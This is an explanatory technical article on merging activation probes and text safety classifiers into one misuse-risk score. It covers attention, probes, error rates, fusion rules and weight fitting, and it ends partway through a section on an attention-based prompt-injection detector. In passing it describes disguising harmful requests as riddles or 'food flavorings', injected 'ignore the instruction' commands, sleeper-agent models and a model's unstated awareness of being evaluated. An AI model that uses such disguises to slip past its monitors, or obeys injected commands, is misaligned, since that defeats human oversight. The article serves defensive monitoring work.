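# Combining signals from attention layers with output safety classifiers in one risk score

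## The two places to look for risk

A large language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A company that wants to catch dangerous use can look in two places. It can use a small detector to turn some of the activations inside the network into a risk score, or it can have a separate classifier, usually a second language model, read and score the text that the user and the model wrote. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does both and merges the two scores into one.

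The internal score can come from the attention layers, which move information from one token to another in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Most published detectors instead read a running total for each token, to which the attention layers and the other layers all contribute, so their results are limited evidence about attention in particular.

### One token through a transformer block

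*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the transformer as a stack of blocks that pass information to one another by addition. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network). Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to the stream.

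Suppose the token is "acid", at position $i$, with residual-stream vector $x_i$. The attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$. It multiplies the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by two other learned matrices, to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Then it compares the query with each key, converts the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values (leaving aside a scaling factor):

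$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights. If the head at "acid" puts a weight of 0.7 on "dissolve", most of what it fetches comes from that word. A final matrix converts $r_i$ into the head's attention output, and the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to $x_i$. The MLP layer then computes its output from the updated vector at position $i$ alone and adds it to that vector. The next block starts from the result.

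Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head reads from is separable from what it reads. Attention weights therefore record only routing. They show that "acid" drew on "dissolve", but not what information it drew. An attention output does hold content, but only what one head or one layer contributed. The residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and every attention and MLP output so far. A detector that reads it benefits from the attention layers' work, but its score alone doesn't show how much of the signal came from attention and how much from the MLPs.

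### What a probe computes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers that take readings at many points of a network without affecting it. A linear probe for harm multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

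$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With three activations of 0.5, −1 and 2, weights of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and a constant of −1, the total $z$, called the logit, is 1 and $p$ is about 0.73. If the detector is well calibrated, about 73% of the cases with this score are harmful, and the logit is the log-odds of harm. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples until $p$ is high for the harmful ones and low for the rest. Real probes use thousands of activations or more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) concatenates the activations of every layer of the model.

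This gives one score per token, and these must be combined into one score for the whole text. The simplest way is to average them, but *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, points out that a short dangerous passage in a long harmless prompt then has little effect on the result. The paper instead uses a moving average that gives half the weight to the newest token's score and half to the average so far. The highest value this average reaches becomes the score of the whole text.

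An attention probe learns how much each token should count. In its simplest form it has a query vector $q$ and a value vector $v$, and computes

$$z = \sum_j a_j\,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \operatorname{softmax}_j(q \cdot x_j)$$

The formula looks like an attention head, but $q$ is one fixed vector that the probe learned in training and applies to every conversation. The model's own heads, which compute a new query at each position, play no special part in the score, so the name "attention probe" can mislead. The attention probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) read the residual stream of a single middle layer of Google's model after a small MLP has transformed it. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) read the residual stream at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.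 The "scoring attention" gate in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) pools hidden states over the tokens within each layer and then over the layers.

"Attention" in these detectors' names describes how they average their inputs. None of them takes the model's attention weights or attention outputs as input. A plain linear probe on an attention head's output would provide a signal from an attention layer, but it would not be an attention probe.

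### What a text classifier reads

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presents a text classifier made by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter language model. The classifier takes a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token is the score. The judgements of the user's messages and the model's can differ. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the reply breaks the rule on criminal planning by suggesting stealing one from a zoo.

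Llama Guard can read the user's message when it judges a response, which makes it an exchange classifier. An output classifier in the narrow sense reads only the response, which makes disguised harmful content harder to detect. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that its reply, on its own, looked like it was about cooking.

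### One exchange from prompt to last token

The same paper gives an example exchange built on a riddle. The user asks how to capture "winter's breath", which comes from joining "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The clues point to hydrogen and table salt, the solution is hydrochloric acid, and the model gives instructions in the same riddling language. The exchange could be innocent, since hydrochloric acid is taught in school chemistry and many people enjoy riddles, but the same disguise would also work for a much more dangerous chemical.

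The model processes the whole prompt before it picks the first token of its reply. By then, attention weights, attention outputs and residual-stream vectors exist for every position in the riddle, and a probe can return a score. A system can then halt generation before the user receives any text, as Meyoyan and Del Corro propose. An exchange classifier running alongside the model can also score the prompt alone at this stage, but an output classifier can't return a score until the model has generated some text.

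Once the reply begins, the model feeds each token it has chosen back into itself to choose the next, and this pass also produces the new token's activations. The probe's score can therefore be updated with each token, whereas a separate classifier lags by at least one forward pass of its own. The exchange classifier of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reads the reply in batches of tokens. As the glass vessel and the cooling vapour appear, it can match them with the clues about hydrogen and salt. A classifier that reads only the reply could follow the laboratory steps but would have to guess the substance.

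A classifier that waits for the complete reply produces its score after the last token, by which time the user of a streaming system has read everything. A combined risk score is therefore updated as more signals become available. At the end of the prompt, it can include at most a probe score and a prompt score; evidence from the response is added later. Both Cunningham, Peng and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on prompts alone.

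### Thresholds and error rates

Whatever the score, someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. Take 100,000 exchanges of which 100 are harmful, and an invented detector at two settings:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless, flagged | 999 | 100 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 98,901 | 99,800 |
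| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of flags that are harmful | 7% | 38% |

At the lower threshold, the false-positive rate is only 1%, but more than nine flags in ten fall on harmless users because there are so many of them. If half of the 100,000 exchanges had been harmful, the same detector at the same threshold would have raised 40,000 correct flags and 500 false ones. Researchers often test on such balanced data, as McKenzie and colleagues did. The proportion of harmful exchanges doesn't affect the miss rate or the false-positive rate, but it strongly affects the share of flags that are correct. Harm is rare in live traffic, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues treat it as a negligible fraction when they calculate costs.

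AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is. With an AUROC of 0.95, a randomly chosen harmful case ranks, on average, below 5% of the harmless ones, which in the example means about 5,000 exchanges. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, yet on test data it caught only 43% of its targets at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%. The targets were "high-stakes" conversations, a wider class than harmful requests.

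Developers have responded by measuring performance at low false-positive rates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compute a version of AUROC over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set thresholds so that each classifier they compare refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weight the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, and 25 times as heavily as the false-positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

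A threshold's reliability also depends on the data used to set it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when moved from a base model to two of its successors. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

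### Why use both

Linear probes and guard models come from separate lines of work. Linear probes began in 2016 as a way to study image-recognition networks, and safety researchers later adopted them. Anthropic trained linear probes on the residual stream of "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately built to misbehave on a hidden trigger, and reached AUROC scores above 0.99. Llama Guard introduced the open guard model in December 2023. By January 2026, Kramár and colleagues had reported the use of probes in Gemini, along with tests in which prompts are passed to a language model when the probe's result is uncertain. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had also developed a production-grade system for Claude that averages the logits of a probe and an exchange classifier.

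*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that falls between looking inside the model and reading its output. It appends a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. Like a probe, the method reuses the model's stored computation, but its verdict is text. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a 1% false-positive rate. This figure measures agreement with that classifier, not the share of real harm caught.

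The simplest argument for a probe is that it takes little extra computation, because it uses activations the model already computes. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. For a network with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that an all-layer linear probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion. The probe can also act before any text appears.

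Activations may contain information that the text does not show. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system to translate activations into readable descriptions. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the activations indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, though its text never mentioned this. These cases support the general claim, but they do not show that a linear probe will detect harm that is missing from the text.

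Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The announcement reports no separate experiment to support this. In earlier work, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, also at Anthropic, warned that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model the attacker is targeting.

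The text classifier scores the model's output. This matters because a probe may give a prompt a high score even if the model then refuses, and a harmless question can still lead to a harmful answer. A text classifier also works with any model, including one whose activations the operator cannot access, while a probe's weights work with only one network or, at best, closely related ones.

Either detector may be useful on its own, but merging their scores makes sense only if they make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence of this when they sent the cases where their probe was least confident to a fine-tuned text classifier with one billion parameters and averaged the two scores. The classifier alone did worse than the probe, but the two together did better than the probe alone.

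## When combining two detectors helps, and how to weight them

A second detector helps when it catches harmful exchanges that the first one misses. Suppose a system flags an exchange whenever either detector flags it. Harm then gets through only when both detectors miss it. If they miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the harmful exchanges, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

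where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula to analyse layered defences around a language model. For two detectors that each miss 10%, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. If the misses are uncorrelated, the pair misses 1%. At a correlation of 0.5 it misses 5.5%, so the second detector catches only 45% of the harm that the first let through, instead of 90%. At a correlation of 1 the pair misses 10% and the second detector is useless.

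The formula holds for detectors that score the same exchange in parallel, as a probe and a text classifier can. It doesn't hold when one defence rewrites the prompt before the next one reads it, or when an attacker writes a new prompt for each detector, because the misses then occur on different inputs. Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs of detectors. If one detector misses 10% and the other 30%, $\rho$ can't exceed about 0.51, and at that value the weaker detector catches nothing that the stronger one misses. At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker detector therefore adds almost nothing here, although the pair in the first example is still useful at that correlation.

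Two detectors' misses can correlate even when the detectors work in very different ways, because some exchanges are hard for both. Suppose 80% of harmful exchanges are plain and 20% are disguised, and each detector misses 1% of the plain ones and 46% of the disguised ones, independently within each group. Each detector then misses 10% overall. If their misses were also independent overall, both detectors would miss the same exchange 1% of the time. Instead, this happens 4.2% of the time, almost always with disguised exchanges.

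### The cost in false positives

A system that flags an exchange whenever either detector does also raises the false positives of both. If two detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, their combined rate is 1.99%. If each also misses 10% of harmful exchanges, then in traffic of 100,000 exchanges with 100 harmful ones, one detector alone raises 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, while the pair raises 99 correct flags and about 1,988 false ones. The operator might have caught the extra nine by lowering the first detector's threshold instead, so a fair comparison holds the false-positive rate fixed.

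Correlation between the detectors on harmless exchanges has the opposite effect from correlation on harmful ones, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains for medical tests. If both detectors tend to flag the same innocent users, fewer innocent users are flagged in total. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the false positives lowers the combined false positive rate from 1.99% to 1.5%.

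Suppose, as a simple model, that each detector's scores follow a bell curve for harmless exchanges and another of the same width for harmful ones, with the centres 3.6 standard deviations apart. At a 1% false-positive rate, one detector misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If a pair flags an exchange whenever either detector does, each must run at a false-positive rate of about 0.5% to keep the total at 1%, and each then misses 15%. The pair misses 2.3% if the detectors' errors are independent, but 8.7% if their misses correlate at 0.5 and their false positives stay independent. When the correlation between misses is above about 0.6, the pair does worse than one detector alone.

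*Fusion by Logistic Regression* (Fellner, Ulery and colleagues, 2006) reports such an imbalance in fingerprint matching, where a true match corresponds to harm here. Scores from different fingers had correlations of 0.17 to 0.47 among true matches but only 0.04 to 0.20 among non-matches.

Combining a strong detector with a weak one can also produce more errors than using the strong one alone. In *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, Daugman considers a weak identity test with false acceptance and false rejection rates of 1 in 100, and a strong one with rates of 1 in 1,000. On 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the strong test makes 200 errors. Accepting anyone who passes either test produces 1,099 false acceptances and 1 false rejection, 5.5 times as many errors. The remedy is to move the weak test's threshold until its false acceptances are about as rare as the strong test's.

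*Studies of Biometric Fusion* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2006), the largest of these studies, directly measured the effect of independence, using police fingerprints and photographs of about 187,000 people. At a false-acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, adding a face score to a fingerprint score cut misses by 64% to 85%, while running two matching programs on the same fingerprint cut them by only 8% to 33%. To estimate the gain from full independence, the study also paired one person's face with another person's fingerprint. These pairs performed almost the same as real face-and-finger pairs, but two fingers from the same person performed well below two fingers from different people. A probe and a text classifier both work from the same conversation, so the face-and-finger figures are an optimistic estimate of the gain from combining them.

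### The likelihood ratio

Flagging when either detector flags is only one way to use two scores. The best way starts from the likelihood ratio. Let $f(s\mid\text{harm})$ be how common a pair of scores $s=(s_1,s_2)$ is among harmful exchanges, and $f(s\mid\text{no harm})$ how common it is among harmless ones:

$$L(s) = \frac{f(s\mid\text{harm})}{f(s\mid\text{no harm})}$$

A ratio of 4 means that such scores are four times as common among harmful exchanges.

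We can divide all possible pairs of scores into small cells, like squares on a map. Flagging a cell catches the harmful exchanges in it but also produces false positives from the harmless ones. An operator limited to a fixed number of false positives catches the most harm by flagging cells in descending order of the ratio of harmful exchanges to false positives until reaching the limit. Swapping a flagged cell for an unflagged one with the same number of false positives can never catch more harm. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and Fellner and colleagues note that it holds for several scores as it does for one.

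The ideal rule for combining two scores never does worse than the better detector at the same false-positive rate, because using that detector alone is one of the rules it could choose. When a combined score performs worse than the better detector alone, the operator has either used a different rule or estimated the likelihood ratio badly.

Estimating the ratio for every pair of scores takes a lot of data. It gets much easier if the two scores are independent given the label, meaning that among harmful exchanges one score carries no information about the other, and the same is true among harmless ones. Each density is then a product of two simpler ones, so the ratios multiply and their logarithms add:

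$$\log L(s_1,s_2) = \log L_1(s_1) + \log L_2(s_2)$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing the scores are the odds before, times the likelihood ratio. Suppose 1 exchange in 1,000 is harmful, a probe's score has a ratio of 4 and a text classifier's score has a ratio of 3. The odds rise from 1:999 to 12:999, so the probability of harm is still only 12/1,011, or about 1.2%. A 50% probability would require a combined ratio of 999.

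If the second score repeats the first, the ratio stays at 4 and the probability is 0.4%. Partial overlap gives a probability in between. For two equally strong detectors in the bell-curve model, whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 in both classes, we divide the sum of the log-ratios by 1.5, and the probability is about 0.5%.

Adding the two detectors' evidence also misses less harm than flagging an exchange when either score is high. In the bell-curve model with independent errors and a 1% false-positive rate, a threshold on the sum misses 0.3% of harm, compared with 2.3% for the either-flags rule and 10% for one detector alone. The sum threshold flags exchanges where both scores are moderately high, but not many of those where one is high and the other very low. When the scores have a correlation of 0.5, it misses 3.3%.

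Dependence distorts the probability more than the ranking. For equally strong detectors, dividing every sum by 1.5 leaves the order of the exchanges unchanged. Fellner and colleagues found almost identical error curves whether they fitted the fingers jointly or added scores fitted separately for each finger, despite the correlations. Where the overlap is stronger or more irregular, an analyst can model both scores together. *Likelihood Ratio Based Biometric Score Fusion* (2008) uses this method and reports consistently high performance on three databases.

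### Putting the scores on one scale

A calibrated detector's logit is not quite a log-likelihood ratio, because it also contains the log-odds of harm before any evidence. Adding two logits counts this starting point twice, so the correct sum is

$$z = z_1 + z_2 - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful. In the example above, the logits are −5.52 and −5.81 and the starting log-odds are −6.91. The corrected sum is −4.42, which is again 1.2%. The mean of the two logits is −5.66, or 0.35%, which is lower than the probe's own estimate of 0.40%. An averaged logit can rank exchanges perfectly well and still be wrong as a probability. It needs its own calibration, and its own threshold.

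The mix of harmful and harmless examples in the training data also shifts the starting log-odds. A detector trained on equal numbers of each has starting log-odds of zero, so its logit can serve directly as a log-likelihood ratio. Fellner and colleagues show that the mix affects only the constant term of a logistic regression, not the weights on the scores.

Many detectors aren't calibrated at all. If a probe's raw score runs from −20 to 20 and a classifier's from 0 to 1, their plain sum is the probe's score with a little noise. Ulery, Fellner and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Selected Biometric Fusion Techniques*, put most of the success of good fusion down to painstaking work on each score separately, after which fusion is just a sum or a product. There are several ways to do that work:

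- Calibration fits a curve from raw score to log-odds on labelled examples. In the simplest version the curve is a straight line, $z' = az + b$. It fails when the examples are unlike the traffic, and it is shaky at extreme scores, where there are few examples.
- Standardisation subtracts the mean score of harmless cases and divides by their standard deviation. It needs no harmful examples, but it gives a weak detector as much say as a strong one. Ulery and colleagues warn that the weaker input can then pull the result down.
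- Conversion to false-positive rates replaces each score with the share of harmless cases that score at least as high. This too needs only harmless data, which an operator has in abundance. Multiplying the converted scores did nearly as well as the best methods in the biometric tests.
- Quantile normalisation sets a low quantile of the scores to 0 and a high quantile to 1, with a straight line between them and a cut-off at both ends.

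Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, use quantile normalisation to combine two risk scores for an AI agent's use of a tool:

$$R' = \frac{R-a}{b-a}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the low and high quantiles of the raw score $R$ on validation data. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. One score reflects what the tool can do in general, and the other reflects the particular request and its context. The system doesn't read activations. Capping scores at 1 is a problem for a safety monitor. If $b$ is the 95th percentile, the top 5% of exchanges all get a 1, so an operator who wants to flag only the top 0.1% of traffic can't use the score to choose among them.

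### Fusion rules and where they fail

Three invented exchanges show how the common rules differ. The logits are calibrated, and the mean probability is the average of their sigmoids.

| Probe logit | Text classifier logit | Mean logit | Mean probability | Maximum logit | Minimum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | 0.63 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | −8 | −1.5 | 0.50 | 5 | −8 |

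Weighted logit averaging computes $z = w\,z_{\text{probe}} + (1-w)\,z_{\text{text}}$. It is the likelihood-ratio rule with an adjustable weight on each source of evidence, and it rests on fairly narrow assumptions. *Know When to Abstain* (2025), on classifiers that may decline to answer, proves that a weighted sum of two optimal scores stays optimal if the joint density is a product with one factor raised to a power. This means the second score's evidence must need the same discount on every input. When it doesn't, as in the third exchange in the table, a disguise that the text classifier handles badly can push the classifier's logit to −8 and cancel a strong alarm from the probe. Limiting how low a logit may go reduces the damage.

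Averaging probabilities limits how far one detector's low score can pull down the combined score, since no probability can fall below 0. Ulery and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, using face and voice data from only 37 people, in which summing probabilities beat multiplying them because the sum was less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Averaging is weaker near 1, where probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 add almost the same amount to the average although their odds differ a hundredfold.

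Logistic regression on the scores learns the weights and the constant from labelled examples:

$$z = b + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$$

Logistic regression puts the scores on a common scale and discounts overlapping evidence in one step, but it needs both scores for every example. Extreme mistakes strongly influence the fit, so a few wrongly labelled conversations with very high or very low scores can move the weights. The weights are also hard to estimate for very good detectors, because the information about them comes from the region where harmful and harmless scores overlap, which may be small. In tests by Ulery and colleagues, logistic regression usually came close to the most accurate method, a product of carefully estimated likelihood ratios.

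A learned non-linear combiner, such as a small neural network, can represent cases where one signal matters more when another is also high. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, compare such a network with a weighted average. Their guardrail uses the text of a conversation, not activations, to measure three signals over several turns: drift from the original topic, the build-up of sensitive information, and the decline in the model's refusals. The best weights for these signals were 0, 0.05 and 0.95, respectively, which gave the average an AUROC of 0.78 on test data. Hand-set weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 gave 0.52, hardly better than chance. The best weights suggest that the first two signals added little on this benchmark, though they may matter for other attacks.

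The network had about 52,000 parameters and could learn shortcuts. In one older set of conversations, every harmful one had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so counting turns gave a perfect AUROC. Mishra and colleagues added training penalties to stop the network from relying on length or on the style of one attack family. Trained only on synthetic conversations, it reached an AUROC of 0.92 on attacks written by people, but its mean AUROC was only about 0.65 on attack families left out of training. A flexible combiner can therefore do far better than a weighted average and still fail on attacks its designers didn't foresee.

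Taking the maximum is equivalent to applying the same threshold to both detectors and flagging when either exceeds it. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (Wang, Wang and Li, 2026) uses the maximum to combine risk levels from a user's words and voice, again without reading any activations, so a calm voice can't lower the risk level set by the words. The maximum suits detectors that miss different attacks, since an attacker has to get past both. However, it includes the false positives of both detectors, and agreement between them doesn't raise the score, so two logits of 2 in the table score no higher than one.

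Requiring both detectors to flag makes false positives rare, but the pair misses anything that either detector misses, so an attacker needs to get past only one. This hardly matters in the bell-curve model. If each detector has a 10% false-positive rate, the pair has a 1% rate and misses 2.0% of harm, slightly less than under the either-flags rule. But in the tests by Ulery and colleagues on real data, requiring both to flag did poorly, and for one pairing of face and finger it did no better than the face matcher alone. The either-flags rule did nearly as well as the best methods. This is probably because real detectors have blind spots that smooth bell curves leave out. Some true matches got a very low score on one input, and no reasonable threshold would have recovered them. A text classifier can likewise give a very low score to harmful text that is well disguised.

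When only yes-or-no verdicts are available, for instance from an outside moderation service, they can be combined with the Chair-Varshney rule, the likelihood-ratio rule for independent verdicts. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015) uses this rule. A "yes" adds the logarithm of the ratio of the catch rate to the false-positive rate. A "no" adds the logarithm of the ratio of the miss rate to the share of harmless cases that pass. For a detector that misses 10% and wrongly flags 1%, a "yes" adds 4.5 and a "no" subtracts 2.3. For one that misses 40% and wrongly flags 10%, a "yes" adds 1.8 and a "no" subtracts 0.8. With two detectors, the rule always reduces to one of the three options that *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) lists as efficient: flag when either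 detector flags, flag when both do, or use one detector alone.

### Keeping the weights non-negative

A fitted regression sometimes gives a detector a negative weight, so that a higher risk reading from it lowers the combined score. This isn't necessarily a bug. Take two detectors whose harmful and harmless scores are 2 and 1 standard deviations apart, with a correlation $r$ between the scores in both classes. The best weights are proportional to

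$$w_1 \propto 2 - r, \qquad w_2 \propto 1 - 2r$$

The weaker detector's weight falls to zero at a correlation of 0.5 and is negative at higher correlations. At a correlation of 0.8, the weaker score mainly measures noise that both detectors share. Subtracting it removes some of that noise from the stronger score, which raises the share of harm caught from 37% to 46% at a 1% false-positive rate.

Giving up the gain from a negative weight can still be sensible. An attacker who learns of the weight can lower the total score by deliberately triggering the weaker detector, for example with alarming but irrelevant words. The gain also depends on a correlation that may change with the traffic. A reviewer would also struggle to explain why a higher score from one detector caused an exchange to pass.

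*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) requires non-negative weights in a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The system combines three scores: similarity to known toxin sequences, hazard ratings by five language models, and closeness to descriptions of known toxins. None comes from a model's activations. Hasan fits an ordinary logistic regression, removes the signal with the most negative weight, and refits until no weight is negative. A rise in any signal then cannot lower the combined score. Weighted averages with non-negative weights already have this property, but a neural combiner has it only if its designers build it in.

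Even with a non-negative weight, a detector can lower an average score, because a very low logit from the text classifier offsets a high score from the probe. Only taking the maximum of the two scores prevents this.

### One classifier for everything

A developer could also feed the activations and features of the text into a single classifier instead of combining two finished scores. In principle this can only help, because each score compresses thousands of numbers into one and may lose the combinations that matter. For example, a mention of "food flavorings" is innocent in most conversations, and so are activations related to chemistry, but the two together may be suspicious. A joint classifier could learn this pattern.

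A large joint classifier is difficult to train because labelled examples of serious misuse are scarce. For the network described above, with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a linear classifier on all the activations has more than 188,000 weights before any text features are added. A regression on two scores has three parameters, so it has far fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training set. Fellner and colleagues make the same point about combining even a handful of scores, because each added score makes the data sparser and the likelihood ratio less certain.

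Separate scores are also easier to maintain. Developers can train the text classifier on millions of conversations from many models and train the probe on the smaller set for which they have activations. They can replace either detector and refit only the few numbers that combine the scores, and if one detector fails, the other still works. Reviewers can also see which detector flagged a conversation. A joint classifier, like a probe, must be retrained whenever the underlying model changes. Mishra and colleagues use an intermediate design, a network that takes eight numbers per turn as input, including the score of an existing moderation filter.

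### Choosing the weights

Developers usually try a range of weights on validation data, which are labelled examples that neither detector saw in training. For each weight, they set the threshold that gives the intended false-positive rate and count the misses, then choose the weight with the fewest. Choosing by AUROC can give a different weight, because AUROC also rises with improvements at false-positive rates that nobody would accept. The "best linear" method of Ulery and colleagues searches for weights at a fixed false-acceptance rate, and it did nearly as well as far more elaborate methods.

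The validation scores have to come from examples that neither detector was trained on, because a detector looks too good on its own training data. If the probe has nearly memorised its training set and the text classifier hasn't, weights fitted on that set will favour the probe even if it is no better on new examples.

The weights rarely need to be precise. With two equally strong, independent detectors in the bell-curve model, equal weights miss 0.3% of harm at a 1% false-positive rate. A 60/40 split misses 0.4%, and even an 80/20 split misses only 2%, compared with 10% for one detector alone. If the validation set is small and the detectors are about equally good, equal weights on calibrated scores are hard to improve on. Very unequal weights should be based on a clear difference in strength or strong overlap between the detectors.

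The best weighting also depends on how the operator will use the score. In *STARS*, settings that gave more weight to the request-based score often found more of the dangerous tool calls but gave less reliable probabilities. On a type of attack held out from training, the combined score ranked high-risk calls better than the request-based score alone (0.44 against 0.41, where 1 is perfect), but it was less well calibrated. Worse calibration is acceptable if the operator only sends the highest-scoring calls to reviewers, but not if they read the score as a probability.

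Choosing weights on the test data makes the result look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 weight settings on a test set with 100 harmful exchanges, and every setting has a true miss rate of 20%. Chance alone moves each measured rate by about 4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would typically show a miss rate of 12% or 13%, and the developer would report an improvement that doesn't exist. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring weights produce similar scores, and it shrinks further with more data and fewer settings. Fellner and colleagues repeatedly fitted their model on nine tenths of their data and tested it on the rest. With almost 65,000 true matches and only a few weights, they found little bias.

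A careful design therefore uses separate data for each decision. Hasan fits the weights on one part, sets the threshold on a second, and tests on a family of toxins that is missing from both. The similarity scores compare each order with a list of known hazards, so Hasan rebuilds that list for every test to exclude the family under test. Zhang and colleagues keep all rewritten versions of one original case in the same part of the data, because otherwise a near-copy of a test case could influence the weights.

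Setting the threshold often takes more data than setting the weights. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a validation set of 10,000 harmless exchanges contains about ten false positives, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Wrong labels also limit how low a miss rate can be measured. Ulery and colleagues found 33 mislabelled people among their 64,867 true matches, which meant they could not measure a miss rate below about 0.05%. Whether a conversation is harmful is much less clear-cut than whether two fingerprints match, and if 2% of the "harmful" examples are actually harmless, a perfect detector will appear to miss 2%.

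## Measurements of what attention layers reveal about risk

A detector can use both the weights and the outputs of attention layers. Attention weights show where each head gets its information, and attention outputs contain the information itself. Researchers have used the outputs mainly to detect harmful requests, and the weights mainly to detect prompt injection, in which a web page, email or other text that the model processes contains instructions the user never gave.

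### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early detector based on attention weights. It needs a prompt that separates a trusted instruction, such as a request to summarise an email, from untrusted data, such as the email itself. The detector looks at the last token of the prompt, because the model chooses the first token of its reply from that position. On ordinary prompts, some heads at this position put much of their weight on the instruction. If the email contains a command to ignore the instruction and do something else, the same heads shift their weight towards the command. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect.

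For each head $h$, the detector adds up the attention weights that run from the last position $n$ to the tokens of the instruction:

$$F_h = \sum_{j \in \text{instruction}} A^{(h)}_{nj}$$

Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that the published code then divides this sum by the head's total weight on the instruction and the data. Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its weight on the instruction, 0.30 on the email and 0.10 on formatting tokens. The instruction's share is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. If an injected command changes the first two weights to 0.15 and 0.75, the share drops to 0.17.

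Most heads don't show this effect clearly, so the method first has to find the ones that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, and paired them with an instruction to say a particular word. They made an attacked copy of each sentence by adding an order to ignore the instruction and say something else. The method keeps a head if

$$(\mu_N - 4\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + 4\sigma_A) > 0$$

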